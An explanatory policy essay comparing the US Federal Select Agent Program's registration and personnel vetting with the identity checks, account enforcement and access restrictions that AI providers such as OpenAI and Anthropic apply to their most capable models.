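# Identity checks and account enforcement for AI services compared with select agent registration

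## What select agent registration and an AI account each control

The United States government uses select agent registration to decide which laboratories, and which people inside them, may hold the pathogens and toxins that would do the most damage if misused. AI companies use identity checks and account enforcement to decide who may use their most capable models and whom to shut out. Both address a similar problem, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can want the same vial or ask the same question, and the request alone does not always show which of them is making it. But controlling a vial is very different from controlling an answer, and the government is in a very different position from an AI company.

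### Select agents and the law behind them

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a US government list of those that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The list includes the toxin ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer anything on the list. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, runs the program jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. CDC oversees agents that threaten people, APHIS oversees those that threaten livestock and crops, and both oversee a few that threaten people and animals, such as the anthrax bacterium.

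Congress set the criteria for the human list in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, which requires the health secretary to consider what exposure does to people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. The secretary must also review the list at least every two years. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, the agent that laboratories most often registered with CDC in 2024 was *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that infects both livestock and people. A revision that took effect in January 2025 removed it from the regulation, the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*.

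Besides live germs, the list covers genetically modified versions of the agents, as well as nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Everything on the list is a physical thing, so it does not include information such as a textbook chapter on anthrax or the knowledge of the scientist who wrote it.

The select agent rules grew out of a fraud and then an attack. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist and former member of the Aryan Nations, obtained three vials of the plague bacterium by mail order. A court convicted him of mail and wire fraud for misrepresenting his reasons for buying them, not for possessing the bacterium (Federal Select Agent Program, 2023). At the time, laboratories did not have to register to send or receive human pathogens within the United States, and nobody had to report the transfers to the federal government (Federal Select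 Agent Program, 2023).

Congress responded with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. The resulting rule, 42 CFR (Code of Federal Regulations) 72.6, took effect in April 1997 and dealt with transfers. In December 2002, CDC's *The Select Agent Rule* (2002) still described a programme in which a laboratory had to register if it planned to send any of 38 agents to another laboratory in the United States. A laboratory that kept agents but did not ship them did not have to register.

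That gap closed after October 2001, when someone posted four letters containing anthrax. The letters made 22 people ill and killed five of them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, a short official history. The same month, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which bars certain kinds of people, called restricted persons, from having select agents. In June 2002, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act extended the controls on transfer to cover possession and use as well. It also gave the Department of Agriculture powers comparable to those of the health department and made the Attorney General responsible for checking names against government databases, which the FBI now does. Three sets of regulations carry out the 2002 Act: 42 CFR Part 73 for threats to human health, 7 CFR Part 331 for threats to plants and 9 CFR Part 121 for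 threats to animals.

Existing laboratories had until 12 November 2003 to register under the new system. APHIS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Biological Agents and Toxins* (2005) describes how, nine days before the deadline, the agencies had to allow provisional certificates because the Attorney General needed more time to finish the background checks. This backlog arose even though the intake was tiny by the standards of an internet service. The programme had 521 registered entities (universities, companies, agencies and other organisations) at the end of 2003, and approved 7,636 people over 2003 and 2004.

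### What an AI customer buys

An AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers known as weights, which runs on the computers of the company that provides it. Most people reach a model through a website or a phone app. Businesses and programmers more often use an application programming interface, or API, which Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, describes as "the service developers use to build Claude into their own products". The customer opens an account and receives a secret key. The customer's software then sends a request over the internet together with the key, the provider's computers run the model on it, and an answer comes back. The weights stay where they were. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Whoever does so holds the model itself, and there is no account for anyone to close.)

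AI providers have borrowed know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking to decide who should have an account. A bank uses these checks to establish who a customer is and what risk that customer brings. It collects and verifies the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. It also tries to understand what the account is for, so that it can later notice and report transactions that do not fit that purpose. US law requires banks to do this, partly through the USA PATRIOT Act, which also barred restricted persons from select agents. Identity verification, which matches a person to a passport or similar document, is only one part of KYC and gives no evidence of what the person intends.

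The select agent rules also contain a small know-your-customer scheme, which may resemble an AI account more closely than registration does. Someone who holds no more than a set amount of certain toxins, such as 1,000 milligrams of ricin, does not need to register. But under the eCFR text, anyone passing the toxin on must use due diligence to identify the recipient, record the legitimate need the recipient claims, and report suspicious activity to CDC. Much like an AI provider, a private supplier may never meet the customer and can record the customer's stated purpose more easily than it can test it.

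### Why providers began to restrict biology

While a model could not help much with a weapon, its developer could call it safe for that reason and pay little attention to who was using it. That argument weakened in July 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks for users. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, the safety document that accompanied the launch, OpenAI said it would treat the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

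Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had put in that class. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, and that it was turning on the matching safeguards as a precaution. It gave the same reasoning for the "thinking" version of GPT-5. The classification is therefore a decision about how to act under uncertainty, and citing it as a measurement overstates it. Fortune took the label to mean that the model can give such help, which is more than OpenAI claimed.

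Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known kind of weapon. CB-2 is a much higher threshold and concerns new weapons. In an outside review of Anthropic's evidence on an earlier model, MCNAIR describes CB-2 as the point at which a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it found that the model did not reach CB-2. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, a wording that suggests the judgement may have been partly precautionary.

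The CB-1 label no longer applies only to a company's best model. Anthropic also gives it to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model that it released in October 2026 for high-volume work such as summarising. Requiring identity documents from everyone who uses a CB-1 model would therefore affect people doing very ordinary things. At this level, Anthropic uses automated filters that try to detect and block requests for weapons help, whoever sends them. For Opus 5.5 it also limited some biology research capabilities "that could be used for harm as well as good", even though the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

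The second kind of restriction affects real scientists. A provider can respond by offering the same model in more than one form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model under two names. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Identity starts to matter once a less restricted form exists, because someone has to decide who may use it, and a filter that reads only the text of a request is poorly suited to making that decision.

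Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, a study of what AI regulation could learn from the Federal Select Agent Program, judge the programme too reactive. Congress created it in response to incidents with agents already known to be dangerous, and its list does not cover pathogens that someone might engineer to be worse. OpenAI, by contrast, made its decision before it had good evidence that the danger was real. Acting early is probably better when a technology moves quickly, but it also restricts honest users to prevent a harm nobody has yet demonstrated.

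### Who decides, and on what authority

The parts in the two regimes line up roughly as follows.

| | Select agents | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the dangerous thing | The registered laboratory | The provider |
| Applicant | The laboratory, and each person who will have access | The customer, whether a person or an organisation |
| Gatekeeper | CDC or APHIS, relying on an FBI records check | The provider |
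| Source of the rules | Statute and federal regulation | Normally the provider's own contract and usage policy |
| What approval brings | Possession of the material | Answers from the model |

The provider appears in two rows, which causes most of the difficulty. CDC loses no income when it turns a laboratory away, because it does not sell anthrax. An AI company that refuses a customer loses a sale, possibly to a competitor with looser rules. It also writes its own rules and can change them without a vote in Congress. (Outside checks on providers do exist, and are discussed later with inspections.) The combination also has an advantage, because every request passes through the provider's computers and the provider can see what a customer is asking for as it happens. A federal inspector who makes occasional visits to a laboratory sees far less of the work.

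Laboratories and the government share the job of deciding who may have access to select agents. The U.S. Code requires a laboratory to decide first which of its people have a legitimate need for access, and then send their names to the government. A university that buys an AI service for its staff could play a similar part if the provider's contract required it.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya draw the comparison differently. They ask whether governments should license the companies that develop AI, much as the Federal Select Agent Program licenses laboratories. In this comparison, the AI developer corresponds to the laboratory because it holds the dangerous thing, and the missing part is a government gatekeeper above it. This seems a fair reading, and nothing about customer accounts contradicts it, but it covers little about the customer. The provider fills the government's role in deciding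 who may open an account and who should lose one.

### Stock can be destroyed, answers cannot

A registered laboratory has the organism in its own freezer. To leave the programme, it must first provide documented proof that it has destroyed all its material or transferred it to another registered entity. If the government suspends or revokes its registration, the rules in APHIS's 2005 notice require it to stop all use immediately, secure the material against theft, loss or release, and follow official instructions on what to do with it. The material stays in the laboratory until somebody carries out the order, so the government depends on the cooperation of a laboratory it has just penalised.

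When an AI provider closes an account, it doesn't have to visit the customer or collect the model, because the customer never had it. The provider stops accepting the account's key, and the customer's next request fails. Few regulators of anything dangerous can withdraw access as quickly or cheaply, though the person behind the account may come back under another name.

An AI provider cannot take back the answers it has already given. They are on the customer's own machine, and the customer can copy them or pass them on, so a certificate of destruction would mean little. Scientists who lose their approval also keep their knowledge, but select agent registration never controlled knowledge. Knowledge is all an AI service provides, so timing matters more. Closing an account after a dangerous exchange limits later exchanges but does not undo that one, so a good deal depends on what the provider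 knows about the customer, and what its filters catch, before it sends the answer.

Someone with a leaked answer still needs the organism or toxin, equipment and some skill to make a weapon, and anyone trying to get a listed agent from an American laboratory is subject to the select agent rules. How reassuring this is depends on how much of the difficulty of making a weapon lies in knowing what to do, and how much in getting the material and handling it. The CB-1 and High thresholds are both based on the view that, for people without much training, knowing what to do is a significant part of the difficulty.

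### How many people each regime has to deal with

At the end of 2024, 230 entities were registered and 8,902 people were approved to work with select agents. The number of entities has fallen by more than half since the end of 2003, while the number of approved people has grown by about a sixth. In September 2026, OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users, which is about 135,000 for every approved person and more than five million for every registered entity.

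Those ratios rule out giving every AI user anything like an FBI records check, but they are otherwise a poor guide because most AI use has nothing to do with biology. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it named writing, coding and health as three of ChatGPT's most common uses. Even most of the health questions presumably come from people who want to treat an illness rather than grow a pathogen. The fair comparison is with the small group of users who want biological help that a provider hesitates to give to strangers.

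The size of that group depends on where the provider draws its line, so any figure is a guess. If one weekly user in 100,000 belonged to it, OpenAI would have about 12,000 people to assess, which is not far from the number the Federal Select Agent Program already handles. If one in 10,000 did, there would be 120,000. The pathogen programme renews each person's approval every three years, and on that cycle 120,000 people would require 40,000 decisions a year. The programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals. Individual vetting might therefore be feasible if the line covered only plainly dangerous requests, but a line that also covered ordinary laboratory biology would probably require something faster and cheaper than the government's method. Many of the people covered by the broader line would also live outside the United States, and the American databases behind an FBI check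 are likely to hold much less about them.

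## Establishing who the applicant is

A laboratory that wants select agents and a company that wants a restricted AI model both start by filling in a form. Federal inspectors then visit the laboratory, which receives a certificate covering particular rooms. The company's application leads to a check of someone's passport and perhaps of an entry in a business register. Either procedure can collect a lot of accurate information about an applicant without establishing what the applicant intends to do.

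### Registering a laboratory

To register, a laboratory first emails CDC or APHIS. Under the guidance in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Application for Registration for Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents*, it gives its name and address, the agents it wants, a brief description of the work, and the name of its responsible official, who will answer to the government for the laboratory's compliance. The agency assigns a contact, who arranges access to the programme's online system and sends a temporary registration number. The responsible official also receives a personal number to use on the form for the FBI's records check.

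The laboratory next completes APHIS/CDC Form 1, which has seven sections. It gives its full legal name and physical address, lists every agent, and names everyone who will have access. It describes its security and its plans for accidents, and completes a separate section for each room, with details such as sinks, floor drains and airflow direction. The last section covers the planned work of each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project), including the largest quantity of agent involved. The laboratory can enter an investigator's work only after that person has passed the FBI check. Entering it starts the scheduling of an inspection, so the government has checked the lead scientist before it visits the laboratory.

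The responsible official signs the form to certify that the laboratory meets the regulations. Inspectors then visit, and the laboratory must correct any problems they find before it receives a permanent registration number. It may request a shipment only after it has that number. The regulation, the eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, allows but does not require the agency to make a certificate conditional on an inspection. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report describes the visit as a normal step for new applicants.

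The FBI also checks who owns and runs the laboratory. For a company, this covers the organisation itself, anyone who owns at least half of it, and anyone who manages its work with select agents. Government bodies and accredited public universities are exempt from these ownership checks, but their responsible officials and staff are still checked. Federal, state and local agencies made up 42% of registered entities in 2024, not counting public universities, so a large share of laboratories are registered without ownership checks.

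A registration certificate lasts at most three years and covers one location, such as a room, a building or a group of buildings. The responsible official must request renewal about 60 days before the certificate expires, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. If that official leaves, the laboratory must notify CDC or APHIS immediately, and it can keep working with its select agents only if it appoints a replacement who has passed the FBI check.

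Most changes between renewals need approval in advance, including new rooms and new projects, but a laboratory can make some changes itself through the online system, such as updating its name or its list of strains. Tracking a laboratory's identity seems to take much less work than tracking its activities. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments, about four for every registered entity. Of these, 551 modified a project, 126 added one, 117 removed one, 47 modified a room or suite, and 46 replaced a responsible official.

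New laboratories are much rarer. The programme had 15 new applications under review during 2024, and only three of them had arrived that year.

| Year received | Applications | Approved in 2024 | Withdrawn in 2024 | Pending at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

One successful applicant had waited at least four years. Applicants may cause some of the delay, since a laboratory still under construction can hardly pass an inspection. The programme's FAQ gives no standard review time because it depends on the scope and complexity of the application. Even so, these waits are far longer than a software company used to opening an account in an afternoon would expect.

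### Verifying an AI customer

OpenAI introduced a "Verified Organization" status in April 2025. It gave verified developers access to OpenAI's most advanced models and did not change access to existing models, according to heise online's *AI access only with verification*. To verify an organisation, a representative had to show a passport or another government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI accepted IDs from about 200 countries, though Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) noted that some organisations might not qualify. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies.

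OpenAI's organisation verification checked a person's ID, which is weak evidence about an organisation. Someone with one passport could verify about four organisations a year. The limit also affected developers who ran several companies, and one of them complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that it applied however many organisations a person administered. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner called the check a "baby step", partly because criminals can take over the login of a customer who has already passed.

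OpenAI has since added a check on the business itself. The current version of its *API Organization Verification* lists business verification and identity verification separately, and a product may require either or both. Advertisers need only the business check. For business verification, an organisation supplies its legal name, its address and accurate information about its activities or intended use. OpenAI may also request a tax or registration number, official documents, and information showing that the person applying is authorised to do so. It may compare these details with business registers and tax records, and screen the applicant for risk.

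To verify their identity with OpenAI, applicants photograph an original ID and take a selfie if asked. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards and residence permits, but not scans, photocopies or digital IDs. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, and the 90-day interval no longer appears in the rules. Approval for one product may not carry over to another, and some models require a separate review. An organisation that fails verification keeps the access it already had, whereas a laboratory that fails select agent registration has no access to the agents.

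Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, and Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported complaints about the change. An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. They then need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera in case Persona requests a live selfie. Persona checks the document and tests for "liveness", meaning that a living person rather than a photograph is in front of the camera. The selfie is meant to confirm that this person is the one the document describes, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*.

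Anthropic first described this procedure only for individuals. The current version also covers organisations, which must give a legal name, an address and a business registration number. The person completing the form shows an ID and may have to take a selfie, as an individual would. Anthropic's listed requirements do not include evidence that this person has permission to act for the organisation.

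Both companies therefore identify customers when something triggers a check, and may have only a name and an email address for those who never trigger one. The select agent rules, by contrast, require approval before anyone handles the material. This difference is defensible because most AI use has little to do with weapons, but it makes the choice of triggers as important as the quality of the check. Neither company's published triggers single out biology, so they do not show whether a person asking unusual questions about a pathogen will ever have to show identification.

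Businesses can also buy access to models through a large cloud company, where "identity" often refers to the accounts of the customer's own staff. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and lets each customer set permissions for its staff, using a login system that connects to their existing accounts. Google gives administrators controls over its Gemini app. These tools help a business decide which of its employees can use a model, but they do not check whether the business is what it claims to be.

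### Four facts and a missing fifth

A check on an applicant can establish that the identity document is genuine, that the applicant is the person it describes, that the organisation exists, and that the applicant is entitled to act for it. Any of these can be true while another is false. For example, a thief can present a genuine passport, and a former employee can name a real company.

| | Document is genuine | Applicant is its holder | Organisation exists | Applicant acts for it |
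|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent registration | Largely left to the employer and the FBI check | Largely left to the employer and the FBI check | Inspectors visit the premises | The laboratory names a responsible official, whom inspectors can meet on site |
| OpenAI, current version | Checked where a product requires ID | Checked if OpenAI requests a selfie | Checked where a product requires business verification | Checked if OpenAI requests evidence |
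| Anthropic, current version | Checked when a prompt appears | Checked if Persona requests a selfie | Organisations give registration details | Not among the listed requirements |

Registration is strongest on the two facts about the organisation. Someone falsely claiming to speak for a university would have to show federal inspectors around its laboratory and give them its paperwork without the university noticing, which would be very hard. The programme gets this protection almost as a by-product of inspecting the building for safety.

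The AI checks are better suited to the two facts about the person. Software can compare a face with a passport photograph remotely, usually in under five minutes, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's page. A business registration number is much weaker evidence. It shows that an organisation with that name exists, but in many countries anyone can look the number up. A person could submit a real company's details with his own genuine passport, and the first three facts would all be true.

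This makes the fourth fact the most important one for a provider to start checking, and the check need not be expensive. The provider could find the organisation's contact details independently and ask whether it had authorised the application, or require the applicant to use an email address on the organisation's own domain. Neither method is as good as a visit, and a dishonest employee with a valid work address would pass both. But they would stop the simplest form of impersonation, and OpenAI's option to request proof of authority suggests that the company is aware of this weakness.

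None of the four facts establishes a legitimate purpose. The laboratory describes its planned work on Form 1, and OpenAI asks about intended use, but in both cases the information comes from the applicant. Inspectors can check the laboratory's answer a little by seeing whether it has the rooms and equipment for the study it describes, but they cannot see whether one of its scientists also has another plan.

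Establishing identity is still useful because a person who has given a real name has more to lose by breaking the rules, and investigators have somewhere to start if something goes wrong. But a provider cannot conclude from an identity check that a customer is safe.

### Proposals to identify customers of computing providers

Some work on know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI concerns a different customer, the developer who rents computers to build a model. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power, most of them cloud companies, to run these checks. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before supplying computing power for advanced AI. The government restricted exports of advanced chips to China,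 but a Chinese company could still use the same chips over the internet.

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers whose computers carried out more than a threshold number of calculations in total. Cloud companies already bill by the hours each chip runs, so they could work out this total without looking at what the customer was doing. Above the threshold, the provider would collect information about the customer, look for fraud, keep records, and report any customer matching a "high-risk" profile specified by the government. A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with industry and revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient. Egan and Heim also suggested that the government could forbid providers from supplying computing power above the threshold to companies on the Entity List, the US list of organisations subject to export restrictions.

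Part of their case is that once a chip has left the country, the government cannot take it back or control how its owner uses it, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment. A vial and an AI account differ in the same way. They prefer monitoring Chinese customers to banning them completely, because they think a ban would lose American companies business and push China to build its own supply.

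The threshold is attractive because it exempts nearly everyone. Like the registration exemption for small amounts of toxin, it also gives people a reason to stay just below it or divide their holdings. Egan and Heim accept that computing providers would need to cooperate to limit this.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal itself was not binding. It also concerned people who rent computing power, so it would do little to identify someone who opens an ordinary account with an AI company and asks questions.

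Egan and Heim state that their scheme addresses the development of models rather than their use. A threshold based on the amount of computing used would work poorly for API customers, because the danger of a biology question has little to do with how much computing it takes to answer. A firm summarising millions of invoices might use far more computing than a person planning an attack. A sensible threshold for an API would depend on the capability a customer wants, and would apply when the customer asks for a model with fewer restrictions on biology.

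### Whether AI providers could register organisations

With the threshold set there, registering organisations looks fairly promising for universities, companies and public laboratories that want a less restricted model for their own scientists. These organisations have a legal identity and an address, and many already have someone in charge of laboratory safety. A provider could ask each one to name a responsible official, who would confirm the organisation's authority, submit a list of users and report when someone left. The provider could easily copy the select agent rule for when an organisation loses that official, as well as the use of certificates that expire. A description of the planned work would also be more useful to a provider than to an inspector, because the provider can compare it with the requests it receives.

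The site inspection would not transfer well to AI services. Visiting a pathogen laboratory shows whether the organisation exists and whether the place is safe to work in, but visiting an office would show only whether the organisation exists. Tying the certificate to a fixed location would not transfer well either, because an API key works anywhere. A provider might restrict a key to the organisation's own network, but many scientists work from home or travel.

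Scale is another difficulty. A provider that registered 500 organisations in a year would approve about 70 times as many as the Federal Select Agent Program approved in 2024. It could do so only by relying on documents and business registers, without the visits that make the government's evidence about organisations so good. Requiring prior approval for every change would also be too slow for research whose questions may change weekly. It would probably be better for organisations to update their own descriptions and for the provider to review only the changes that introduce more dangerous work.

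Independent researchers need a separate route. The select agent regulation lets an individual register and act as their own responsible official, but it is based on the assumption that most registrants will be organisations. AI providers cannot assume this, because many developers work alone. If providers accepted only organisations, they would shut out some of these developers and encourage others to form a company just to get a registration number, from which the provider would learn almost nothing.

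The hardest case is a customer that builds the model into a product for other people. A registered laboratory has to name everyone who will have access to its select agents. An API customer may have thousands of users unknown to the AI provider, and registering that customer identifies only the business, not its users. OpenAI advises API customers to know their own customers, but this falls well short of requiring them to name each user. For access to a less restricted biology model, the provider could require the business to verify each user, or forbid it to offer the model to outsiders. The second rule is much easier to write into a contract, and it suits the organisations for which registration works best, those whose own staff will use the model.

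## Deciding whether a person may have access

Someone with a genuine passport and a real employer may still be unsafe to trust with something dangerous. The select agent rules divide that decision between the FBI and the employer. The FBI searches government records for facts that bar a person by law. For the most dangerous agents, the employer also judges whether the person is reliable, both before access begins and for as long as it lasts. AI providers can copy some of the records search, and they already refuse customers who are on sanctions lists or live in certain countries. But they lack an employer who sees the person every day, and the 2001 anthrax letters suggest that this daily contact may matter more than the records search.

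### The FBI records check

Anyone who wants access to a select agent needs a security risk assessment. After the laboratory names someone in the programme's online system, that person sends FBI form FD-961 and fingerprints to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. The group searches criminal, immigration and other government records and reports the result to CDC or APHIS, which then grants or refuses access. Nobody interviews the applicant or calls a former supervisor, as an investigator might for a security clearance.

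The search looks for the nine kinds of restricted person listed in 18 USC 175b(d)(2). The Federal Select Agent Program reported how many people the FBI identified as restricted in 2024 and why.

| Statutory bar | People identified in 2024 |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful user of a controlled substance | 3 |
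| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |
| Adjudicated "a mental defective" (the statute's wording) or committed to a mental institution | 1 |
| Fugitive from justice | 0 |
| National of a country the US designates a sponsor of terrorism, unless a US permanent resident; or anyone acting for such a country | 0 |
| Dishonourably discharged from the US armed forces | 0 |
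| Member or agent of a terrorist organisation | 0 |
| Total | 18 |

These bars leave no room for judgement. A conviction counts if the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison, even if the court imposed no prison sentence, so an old fraud conviction can exclude a scientist whose colleagues trust her. The 2002 Act separately allows CDC or APHIS to refuse or limit access for someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of being a foreign power's agent.

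The year's 18 restricted persons and 4,210 approvals imply a refusal rate of about 0.4%. The rate is approximate because researchers taken on by several laboratories are counted more than once among the approvals, but the error is probably small. At the end of the year, 8,902 approved people held 9,225 approvals, an overlap of less than 4%, and removing a similar overlap from the year's decisions would still leave a rate of about 0.4%. The FBI found between 10 and 30 restricted persons in each year from 2015 to 2023, so 18 was not unusual. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost.

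This low rate is hard to interpret because the disqualifying criteria are public and a laboratory can ask about them before it submits a name, so people who would fail probably seldom apply. The reasons for refusal are more informative. Unlawful presence and past convictions account for 13 of the 18 refusals, and none was for a link to terrorism. In practice, the check mostly finds people with recorded legal trouble, which is a rough sign of unreliability but weak evidence that someone wants to spread plague.

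Each assessment lasts three years before renewal and can support approvals at several laboratories, so a visiting researcher does not need a new assessment at each laboratory.

### The employer's judgement

The rules also require a suitability assessment for access to Tier 1 agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. This requirement, added in 2012, is in the security section of the regulations (42 CFR 73.11). In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered entities were registered for at least one Tier 1 agent.

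The laboratory must write down how it will assess each person before granting access, how it will keep assessing them afterwards, and how its responsible official will share relevant information with its safety and security staff. The continuing assessment must include reports by staff, about themselves and their colleagues, of anything that could affect a person's ability to work safely or to protect the agents from theft, loss or release. The laboratory trains its staff in how to make these reports and what happens after a report.

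Before granting access, an employer might confirm a scientist's degrees, call people who have worked with her and ask about gaps in her career. Later, she might report that a new medicine makes it hard for her to concentrate, and stay out of the laboratory until she has finished taking it. A technician might mention that a colleague has become secretive or has started coming in alone at night. The regulation does not specify what should disqualify someone, so two laboratories could reasonably reach different decisions about the same person.

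The great advantage of this system is that it can detect a change in someone who was reliable when hired. Its weakness is that it relies on staff to report themselves and each other. A scientist who reports her own depression may lose the access her career depends on, and a colleague who reports her may lose her friendship. How well the system works probably depends a good deal on whether staff expect a report to lead to help or punishment.

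### The anthrax letters as a test

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who already had permission to handle anthrax, sent the 2001 letters. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked since 1980 at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where he looked after a flask of anthrax spores labelled RMR-1029. Investigators used genetic tests to link the spores in the letters to that flask. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

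A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. It also said that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI had other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory before the mailings. Any lesson about personnel vetting that assumes his guilt therefore rests on a plausible but unproven conclusion.

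There were no security risk assessments in 2001, but Ivins would probably have passed one. He was an American citizen with no disqualifying conviction, and at that time he had not been committed to a mental institution. He kept working with anthrax for several years after the checks began in 2003, so he presumably passed one then.

Ivins's employer, the Army, had a better chance of detecting his problems. A federal court allowed a panel of behavioural experts, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, to read his sealed psychiatric records, and the panel's report became public in 2011. The panel found that he had a long history of serious mental disturbance, which began before the Army hired him. He had been obsessed with a college sorority, had broken into its houses and had harassed one of its members. The panel thought that this history should have disqualified him from holding a security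 clearance. Ivins had signed forms that let the Army look into his medical history, and the panel concluded that the Army could have found the disqualifying information if anyone had followed up. Another sign came in 2000, when he described his paranoid thoughts in emails to a former colleague.

This part of the panel's work does not depend on whether Ivins sent the letters. His record should have disqualified him, yet he worked with anthrax for decades, and the institution that employed him had the means to discover that record. The case is a good argument for suitability assessments, which make someone responsible for asking the questions that nobody asked about Ivins. It also shows that having a procedure is not enough, since the Army already had one for vetting and did not carry it through.

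Hindsight may distort the panel's view, because it started with a man the FBI had already named and looked back for signs of trouble. An employer judging in advance sees many people who have had psychiatric treatment, almost none of whom will ever hurt anyone. If treatment alone put their jobs at risk, some would avoid it, and their employers would know even less about them.

### Sanctions lists and country limits

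AI providers also turn some people away by rule. US sanctions law generally forbids American companies from serving anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which includes terrorists, weapons dealers and officials of hostile governments. A provider compares the customer's name with the list and uses details such as date of birth to distinguish listed people from others with the same name. This check does little unless the provider has verified the customer's identity, because a customer can type a different name.

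AI providers also limit access by country. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the places where they offer their services, and a provider can use an internet address, telephone number or payment card to estimate a customer's location. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported places such as China, wherever those companies operate. A provider may therefore consider where customers live, which passports they hold and who owns their employer. These can conflict, as with a Russian engineer working in New Zealand, who has a passport from an unsupported country and an address in a supported one.

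The select agent rules restrict access by nationality far less than the rule the US government applied to two AI models in June 2026. The statute bars non-resident nationals of a few countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. A French scientist with a valid visa can work with anthrax in an American laboratory once she passes the same records check as everyone else.

### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

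Anthropic split access to the predecessors of the 5.1 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in the same way. It offered Fable 5 to the public and, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, limited Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers.

On 12 June 2026, within days of launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,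 Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its identity checks could not have solved the problem, because they reached only customers who had triggered a verification prompt, and they accepted driving licences, which in many countries do not show citizenship. Business customers' users would have been even harder to check, because Anthropic often does not know who they are. The National Law Review warned that a company could break the rules if a foreign employee used the model through an internal tool that called Anthropic's API.

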